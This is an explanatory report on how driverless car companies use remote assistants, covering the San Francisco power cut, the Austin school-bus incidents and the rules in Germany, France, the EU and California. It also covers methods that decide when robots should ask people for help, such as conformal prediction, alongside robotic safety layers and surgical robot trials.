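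Unlike a driver watching the road, a Waymo remote assistant normally learns of a situation only when the software sends a question about it, so nobody can veto decisions the software makes without sending one. A slow answer has left a car blocking traffic, and a wrong answer has sent a car past a stopped school bus.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant sends advice or a confirmation to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, while a remote driver controls the steering, braking and speed. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff can do. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes only remote assistance. Staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a lorry, and the lorry follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

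According to Tesla's letter, its remote operators can send a car small commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, and can drive it directly when everything else has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car can't exceed 10 mph under their control. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field team.

The speed cap matters because a remote driver sees slightly delayed video, and each command takes time to reach the car. Tesla did not disclose these delays, but assuming they total 0.4 seconds and the operator takes one second to react, a car travels about 6 metres before it starts to brake at 10 mph and about 28 metres at 45 mph.

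Waymo has built a very limited tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

The table combines the companies' letters with their later answers to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

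| Company | Where the assistants work | One-way delay | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
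| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Assess the scene and suggest paths |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects to both the distance and the licences. The licences are the stronger objection, because some requests depend on local traffic law, whereas the distance adds only 100 milliseconds to the several seconds an assistant takes to look and answer. Waymo says it trains these assistants in local road rules and gives the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions, only to staff in the United States.

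Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, a schedule that fits research on vigilance better.

### One request from start to finish

The software sends a request when it cannot clearly classify a situation, such as an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's letter, the company's software may also send one as an extra check when it could proceed with confidence. Waymo's system then assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question.

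The agent sees the scene through the car's sensors. Zoox's tool shows the sights and sounds the car's system detects, along with its planned actions. Motional gives its agents feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin.

Some requests from the car need only a fact, such as whether anyone is still inside. In others, the car proposes a plan, and the agent approves it or draws a different path. In Motional's example, a car is stuck in a crowded pick-up area, and the agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.

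The car's software then checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, and may delay or reject it. Waymo cites a case in which a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and set off once the road was clear.

The car continues to control its own driving while it waits for a remote agent to reply. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The agent is therefore in the loop only when the car stays stopped until someone replies.

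What a car does while it waits for remote help also affects which automation level it should be assigned. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, belongs at level 4. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Aurora's lorries are supposed to pull off the road safely if nobody responds. Motional's cars stay stopped if the problem can't be solved remotely, and the company may send someone to the scene.

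Assistants also help after crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had no part in the braking, which the car had to do without waiting for a person.

### The intervention rates that companies withheld

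Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changes the vehicle's driving plan. None disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information, Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests its cars have become better at driving around such obstacles, but the percentages don't indicate how many requests remain.

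Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide the rates because they would show how limited the systems are, according to Futurism. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, which resolves most of them itself. This is partly right, because a car that requests help needlessly every mile may be more capable than one that needs help every ten miles. The most informative figure would be how often a car could not have continued without an answer. Waymo has told California's regulator that determining this sometimes requires an expert to review the stop, but it could publish results from a sample.

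On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. He was also preparing a bill to set standards for delays, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases the car also sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment.

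Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services:

- From about noon, signals began to fail. Waymo's cars crossed them for several hours without notable problems.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo started to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume. Assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them.
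- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

During the power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and 829 of the cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. In those 11 hours they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car, sometimes from a parking place out of traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that police, fire or other emergency staff moved by hand.

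Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include cars held up by congestion and other drivers, so that count would overstate failures. The count of crossings could hide failures, because it includes any car that eventually crossed, even after a long wait. Waymo's two accounts don't disclose how long the typical car waited for a person.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested three others: the wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected every suggestion, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo confirmed that there was a backlog, but not whether poor management made it worse. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrived would work badly in that case, because a car at the back can't leave until the one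 in front has moved.

### How a queue of questions grows

A backlog can form quickly, as a calculation with invented request rates shows. If each of 70 assistants takes 20 seconds per request, together they clear 210 requests a minute. If 300 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and the next one to send a request will wait more than four minutes.

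The backlog has a limit because a waiting car does not send the same question again. Even if all 829 cars in the area were waiting, the last would get its answer in just under four minutes. The real waits may have been longer, since the 70 assistants also serve other cities and some may not have been qualified to answer this question. The number on duty that evening may also have been different, because Waymo published the figure of 70 two months after the power cut.

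An operations manager who watched only the waiting times would see almost nothing wrong until shortly before the cars began to block junctions. If requests arrive at random at 200 a minute, which is 95% of capacity, the usual queueing formula gives an average wait of only three or four seconds. At 210 a minute the queue of requests has no stable length, and above that it grows steadily.

On an ordinary day, a blocked lane in Phoenix is unrelated to one in Los Angeles, so requests are spread out and a small pool of remote assistants can serve a large fleet. But a power cut can make hundreds of cars request help with the same problem within minutes. The average number of requests per car is therefore a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs.

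Clearing 300 requests a minute would take 100 assistants instead of 70. Waymo could also avoid the backlog by eliminating 30% of requests, and it chose this second approach.

### From single approvals to advance authorisation

After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively", in its words. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request fewer confirmations. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner.

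Waymo's change replaces many separate approvals with something close to advance authorisation. Where a person might previously have confirmed a crossing for one car at one junction, a decision about a whole district now lets many cars cross many junctions without requesting confirmation. The company gives this permission for many cars, whereas a driver who switches off lane-change confirmation gives it for only one. Waymo says only that the change reduces requests, so some crossings may still need a person's confirmation.

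In the earlier expected-loss model, the loss from waiting rose sharply during the day. At noon, a car waited a few seconds for confirmation. By 5:30 pm, it could be left standing in a junction while traffic backed up behind it, possibly including an ambulance.

In exchange, one mistake can now affect many more cars. If an assistant wrongly confirms a crossing, one car goes when it shouldn't, but if Waymo marks the wrong district, or leaves the mark in place after the lights come back, the error affects every car there. The mark also can't describe individual junctions. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and an assistant looking at the pictures might have noticed an officer the software had missed. With fewer confirmations, the software has to recognise more of these officers without help. Waymo's accounts contain no figures on unsafe crossings before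 or after the change, so they do not show how often the confirmations had prevented one.

A company can also limit the number of cars instead of the number of questions. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre when necessary. Taking cars out of service keeps the approval requirement in place when conditions are at their worst, but it leaves passengers without a ride. Letting cars proceed without approval whenever assistants are busy would keep them in service but weaken the checks when the streets are most confusing.

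### Watching three, five, seven or nine vehicles

Some companies may want people to watch their vehicles continuously as well as answer requests. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested this job in a simulated control room. Each of 24 participants monitored fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They watched a video from each vehicle and had to notice which ones were stuck and needed help. They then assigned those vehicles to an imaginary colleague instead of solving the problem themselves.

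About once every ten minutes, each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt an intervention. These situations lasted 51 seconds on average. One arose about every 200 seconds with three vehicles and every 67 seconds with nine, so with nine, a second vehicle would often need attention before the first had moved. Participants also saw harmless stops, such as at traffic lights.

The screen showed a timer for each stopped vehicle and a text message with the reason for the stop. A coloured border around the video turned amber once the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. To test the amber alert, Bogg and Birrell removed it from the last event of one vehicle in each trial. Participants intervened more often without the alert, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. They suggest that the alert reassured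 people that the system had detected the delay.

That reassurance is useful when a vehicle is only waiting for a passenger, but harmful when the vehicle is stuck. Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs accounted for 54% of the unnecessary interventions, probably because participants couldn't see whether the passenger was making progress. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to step in (correlation of 0.83).

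Participants mostly followed the vehicle's messages, intervening 92% of the time when it requested help and holding back 94% of the time when it did not. This is efficient if the messages are right, but a supervisor who follows them adds little protection if the vehicle fails to detect that it is in trouble.

The 2026 paper focuses on the alert and does not establish how many vehicles one person can safely watch. A companion article from 2025 covers performance by fleet size. Because the alert was missing only from the last event, tiredness or practice could explain part of the effect. The trial lasted 15 minutes, so it provides little evidence about the end of an eight-hour shift. Nobody in the study had to give advice that a vehicle would act on, so the results apply less to Waymo's assistants, who answer questions and don't monitor, than to a future supervisor who watches many screens.

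### When the software passes a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta reported six more.

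Waymo traced a cause of its cars' school bus violations to a software feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), a car could stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the path. The papers don't mention any request to a remote assistant. The software reached the wrong conclusion by itself, and nobody who could have vetoed it was watching.

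Waymo gave a different explanation for an Atlanta case that prompted the first federal inquiry, saying that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and the stop sign were not visible (ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*). This was also an error by the car's own system, but one of perception.

Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and announced a formal recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. By 1 December, after the update, it had received a 20th citation there, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over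 robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

### When the assistant gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was loading students. The NTSB reports in its preliminary findings that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

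The vehicle had stopped correctly, but a false answer from the remote assistant led it to commit a violation. The software contributed by sending a query about lights and stop arms that it should have been able to recognise, and by acting on the reply. The December recall had addressed a different fault.

Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The claim is probably sound when an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, because the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. It is probably weak when the software asks for a fact because it is unsure, since it then has little basis for rejecting the answer. The road past the bus may also have been clear at that moment, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong, even though the manoeuvre was illegal and a child could have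 stepped out.

The office also wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture because the connection was slow. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's centres in the Philippines. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide a stop arm that stays out for many seconds. The preliminary findings do not explain why the agent answered "No".

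A second opinion could reduce such errors. If one assistant in 100 wrongly answers "No", two assistants judging independently would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. The actual reduction would be smaller because both would look at the same pictures and often make the same mistakes. A safer design would keep the car stopped whenever its own sensors still indicate a possible stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. The car would wait longer behind some buses, but that delay is small compared with the possible harm to a child.

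### Where the federal inquiries stand

The NTSB is also aware of a 14 January incident in Austin involving a bus on a special-needs route (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). It later began investigating another from 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026)). Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not appear before 2027.

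In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

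Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA also intends to identify what caused the later incidents. The cause determines the fix, because retraining remote assistants would address their wrong answers but not a car's failure to request help, which would need a software update. The published reports don't separate the later incidents by these two causes, and they clearly document a wrong answer from an assistant only in the 12 January case.

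### Rules for remote supervisors

Germany has the clearest approval requirement. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but need not watch it constantly. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay in or return to a minimal risk condition.

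Under that procedure, a car behind a school bus would have to request permission to pass, rather than only asking whether the bus's signals were active. The supervisor would then know that answering "yes" would let the car pass. This helps only if the software detects that passing would break a rule, which Waymo's software failed to do in the autumn of 2025.

The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) sets out the definition of "remote intervention" in French law. An authorised person outside the vehicle may activate or deactivate the system, order, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, acknowledge one that the system proposes, or change the route. The ministry's non-binding analysis distinguishes this from remote driving and from remote viewing, in which the person takes no action. When an operator acknowledges a proposed manoeuvre, the automated system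 remains responsible for carrying it out.

French law requires remote operators to hold a driving licence for the category of vehicle concerned. It also distinguishes the operator, who intervenes, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures. The Austin case showed why the second role is needed, since someone has to check the answers operators give.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, forbids a remote intervention operator from driving the vehicle. Tesla's direct control from an operations centre would not fit that role. If a vehicle's safety depends on remote staff, the manufacturer's test scenarios should include cases where those staff are absent. The approval authority must also consider lost connections and operators' errors and misunderstandings. These provisions would allow an authority to ask about an overloaded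 control room, because a car that waits four minutes for an answer is in much the same position as one with no operator.

Two California agencies share oversight. The Department of Motor Vehicles sets training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox says it meets, and reviews Nuro's California-based assistants before they appear on the company's permits. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on long stops. In January 2026 it asked Waymo whether the power cut had revealed safety problems that the commission should regulate, and Waymo said it had not. AB 1777, a state law in force since July 2026, requires companies to give emergency crews a voice link to a remote operator. It also lets officials order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must pass on the order within two minutes. Such an order could have cleared streets during the power cut before Waymo chose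 to suspend its service.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's report. The German, French and EU rules described here don't limit how many vehicles one person can supervise or how long that person can take to answer. A fixed number of vehicles would be a crude limit, because the workload depends on how many questions the vehicles send at once. A regulator could instead require companies to show how long their cars would wait if every car in a city asked for help within the same few minutes.

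## When should a robot stop and ask?

A robot should stop and ask when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the delay and interruption of asking, provided a person can answer before the harm occurs. This approach falls between requiring approval for every action and never asking. A kitchen robot might put away twenty plates without asking, then ask which of two bowls its owner wants in the microwave. The owner is in the loop only for the decisions the robot refers to them.

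Setting the threshold is the hard part. Many robots plan with large language models, which can give a high confidence score to a wrong action. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80%" therefore doesn't determine the error rate, because the robot might be right 60% or 95% of the time at that score. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold using the model's record on past examples instead of assuming its scores are accurate.

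### Conformal prediction step by step

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, needs a calibration stage before the robot enters service:

1. Engineers collect N example situations typical of the robot's future work.
2. For each example, the language model proposes four candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a score between 0 and 1.
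3. Engineers label the correct action and subtract its score from 1. A large result means that the model rated the correct action poorly.
4. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the N results from smallest to largest. The result at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is q.

In service, the robot scores the candidates for each new situation and keeps every action that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. The guarantee is

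P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

where x is the new situation, y is the correct action and C(x) is the set of actions the robot keeps. In words, the set contains the correct action at least 1 − ε of the time. This holds because a new situation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to fall at any position when sorted among them.

The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are poor, but the robot then keeps more candidates and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the share of correct plans in a kitchen task stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks, up from 67%.

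### Two bowls and a microwave

Suppose engineers calibrate a robot on 19 examples and accept a 15% error rate. The position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th result is 0.70, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

The owner says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The table gives invented scores for that instruction and for a clearer one.

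| Candidate action | "The bowl" | "The plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Put a bowl in the sink | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After the vague instruction, two actions pass, so the robot asks which bowl the owner means. After the clear one, only the action using the plastic bowl passes, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

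If the owner accepts an error rate of only 5%, q becomes the largest of the 19 results. Suppose it is 0.92, which lowers the threshold to 0.08. The metal bowl then passes the threshold even after the clear instruction specifying plastic, so the robot still asks "plastic or metal?"

Nineteen examples are too few in practice. The 85% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the true figure for any one set of 19 typically differs from it by about 8 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which reduces the typical difference to under 2 points. They also made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the particular set they drew.

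A robot that makes ten independent choices, each right 85% of the time, gets the whole plan right only about 20% of the time. For longer tasks, KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences of actions, using the lowest score that the correct action received at any step.

### How often the first robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. In the first test, an arm sorted three toy foods to suit a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen received ambiguous requests, such as one to dispose of "it" when both an apple and a bottle of water were on the counter. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with one that added actions, highest-scoring first, until their combined score passed a set level.

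| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Adding up scores | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Adding up scores | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the completion rate in the sorting test, but KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so a robot doing ordinary housework might ask less. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the rate of completed tasks fell short because the guarantee covers only the robot's choice of action, not its execution.

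### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions differ from those in the robot's calibration examples. A threshold set in an office kitchen may not suit a home with a toddler, and the problem may not show up in the scores. Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee applies only to the average across situations. If a robot is right in 97% of plain situations and 37% of ambiguous ones, and four situations in five are plain, it is still right 85% of the time overall.

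The correct action may also be missing from the candidates. KnowNo's fifth option lets a person supply it, but this works only if the robot has detected the relevant objects. If its camera software misses the plastic bowl behind a kettle, the language model receives a description with only one bowl in it, a single action passes, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. Conversely, the candidates may include a plausible action that the robot cannot physically carry out. *LBAP* (2024) addresses this by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible.

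Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person is wrong in 5% of those, wrong answers would cause about 3% of all tasks to fail, and more if the person approves by habit.

KnowNo also counts every error equally, so putting an apple in the wrong bin counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, which can start a fire. *CASEL* (2026) makes this objection to systems that decide by uncertainty alone. Two actions may each have a 20% chance of being wrong, even though one is a search the system can repeat and the other is a transfer it can't reverse. CASEL estimates the chance of failure, the consequences, whether the action is reversible, how ambiguous the request is and how old the evidence is, then chooses how closely to check the action.

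Under the earlier expected-loss model, the simplest such rule makes the robot ask when pL > c, where c is now the loss from asking a question. Suppose c = 1. A robot that is 98% sure the bowl is microwave-safe should ask if a fire would mean a loss of 500, because 0.02 × 500 = 10. A robot that is only 70% sure which drawer the spoons belong in should go ahead if a mistake would mean a loss of 2, because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The weakness is that the robot now has to estimate harm as well as the chance of error, and may misjudge both. CASEL is also designed for software agents, which can often undo an edit, whereas a robot can't reverse a spill of boiling water.

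### Requests from robots without a list of options

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and an instruction directly into movements. These models don't produce a short list of plans to score, and their errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to predict when a robot arm in a toy kitchen needed help, using uncertainty signals from the model controlling the arm. They compared the network with conformal thresholds set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. In familiar conditions, one threshold met that target by catching 82% of those steps, but about two-thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary. The network caught 78%, and only a fifth of its requests were unnecessary. However, training it required an expert to label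 individual steps, and those labels involved some personal judgement.

When the researchers moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones, the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The accuracy of thresholds calibrated on step labels fell to 45%, and the trained network's accuracy fell to 76%. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating failure detectors on deliberately altered scenes.

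*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, a system that predicts how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's and asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. The researchers calibrate this threshold on whole tasks instead of single steps. They run complete tasks at many candidate thresholds and count the failures. They keep the thresholds whose failure counts would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were above a set limit, then choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

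For example, suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate and engineers test ten settings on 200 tasks each. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, they allow each setting a risk of at most 0.5%. A setting with 24 failures passes, because a robot with a true failure rate of 20% would have 24 or fewer failures only about 0.2% of the time. A setting with 30 failures does not pass, because the same robot would have 30 or fewer failures about 4% of the time.

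In simulated tasks with the π₀-FAST model, R2-VLA raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0% while asking for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right moments. Across three models and four sets of tasks, R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 cases.

Those targets were modest. On the longest tasks, the target was a 40% success rate, and the same robot reached 43% while asking for help at 66% of decision points. The "expert" was another trained model, which answered every request immediately. If a robot made one decision a second, a human expert would have to supply a movement about every two seconds, which is close to operating it by remote control. R2-VLA stores the corrections for later use, and it asked less often over successive rounds, but engineers have to recalibrate the threshold after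 every round.

A threshold based on task success still doesn't limit harm, because a robot can complete a task unsafely, for example by swinging a cup past someone's face before delivering it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a simulator benchmark in which tabletop robot models that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes.

### Learned judgement inside fixed limits

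Developers therefore don't rely on requests for help alone. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind, states that vision-language-action models may need to work with separate, safety-critical low-level controllers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, in which a model reasons about whether an action is safe and lower-level systems handle dangers such as collisions.

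The lower layers don't need information about the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) lists caps on speed and motor torque, virtual fences around the work area, joints that absorb shocks, and sensors that stop the arm on contact. If the model commands a speed of 1 metre per second and the controller caps it at 0.25, the arm moves at 0.25. A collision at that speed has a sixteenth of the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

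Fixed limits can't prevent harm that depends on what an object is. For example, a robot can place a can of flammable liquid on a hotplate while staying within its limits on speed, force and area. Robocurve, which tests robots for such failures, got robots to attempt this and to try to stab a baby-like doll. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, the robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of Robocurve's tests, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. A learned safety check that uses the same cameras may fail along with the robot's other judgements, but a torque limit in the joints would still work.

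Learned judgement is also unreliable about a robot's own limits. *ARC* (2026) reports results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tested whether leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respected the limits of a particular robot body. Every model broke the rules in at least 30% of cases when it also had to reason about physics and images. Newer models may do better, but a controller that the model can't override should still enforce force limits.

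Google DeepMind's next generation of robotics models put a reasoning model above the one that produces movements. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can give the reasoning model access to the movement model as a tool, so the system can refuse or ask before anything moves. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human intervention when uncertain.

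The reasoning model can also bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, but it isn't a substitute for certified sensors. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the earlier version of this feature, in Gemini Robotics 1.5, "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor in November 2026. According to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*, Google found that the new model's method of steering around hazards increased safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. These are the developer's own figures and they are relative, so a 43% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%. At 86%, the robot would still complete about one task in seven unsafely or not at all.

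### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiments

In surgery, a wrong cut can't be undone, but there is little time to ask questions when an artery is bleeding. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that they had tested a surgical robot system called SRT-H on gallbladders removed from pigs.

SRT-H learned from recorded demonstrations and uses two models. One converts camera images into short instructions in words, and the other turns each instruction into movement. When a movement goes wrong, the first model can issue a correction. The researchers tested SRT-H on one stage of gallbladder removal, which they divided into 17 tasks. In this stage, the surgeon closes a duct and an artery with six clips and then cuts both.

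The robot completed the stage on all eight test organs without human correction. It sometimes went off course but corrected itself. People still had to change its instruments. With only eight trials, the results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a robot that needs human correction in up to 31% of operations.

Removed organs don't bleed as a patient does or move with breathing, so the experiments can't show how the robot would respond if blood covered the camera or the anatomy shifted between a decision and a cut. They also can't show whether a patient would recover, because a bile leak may go unnoticed for days. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. By the 3/n rule used earlier, it would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that a robot does no worse.

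The result also doesn't show that the robot would ask for help when it should. To test that, researchers would need to give it cases it can't handle, such as a scarred gallbladder with an unusual duct, and count how often it stops before the cut. For surgery on patients, a designer could require human approval for the two cuts however confident the robot is, and let it request help with the other 15 tasks only when it is uncertain. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot is a partial precedent. In experiments published in 2022, it stitched the intestines of live pigs after an operator chose among the plans it generated.

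### Whether the person can answer in time

With KnowNo, the robot asks for help before it starts a step, when it can usually wait for an answer. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may reach the threshold for asking halfway through a movement, for example while holding a pot of boiling water. It can then stop and ask safely only if it can hold the pot steady until someone answers.

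In Karli and colleagues' real-time tests, the network trained on expert labels first asked for help at about the sixth step of failed attempts. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded didn't ask until about the eighth, sometimes after the task had already stalled. The network trained on expert labels also asked more often during successful attempts, averaging 0.7 requests per attempt compared with 0.1, so a designer who wants the necessary questions earlier has to accept more needless ones.

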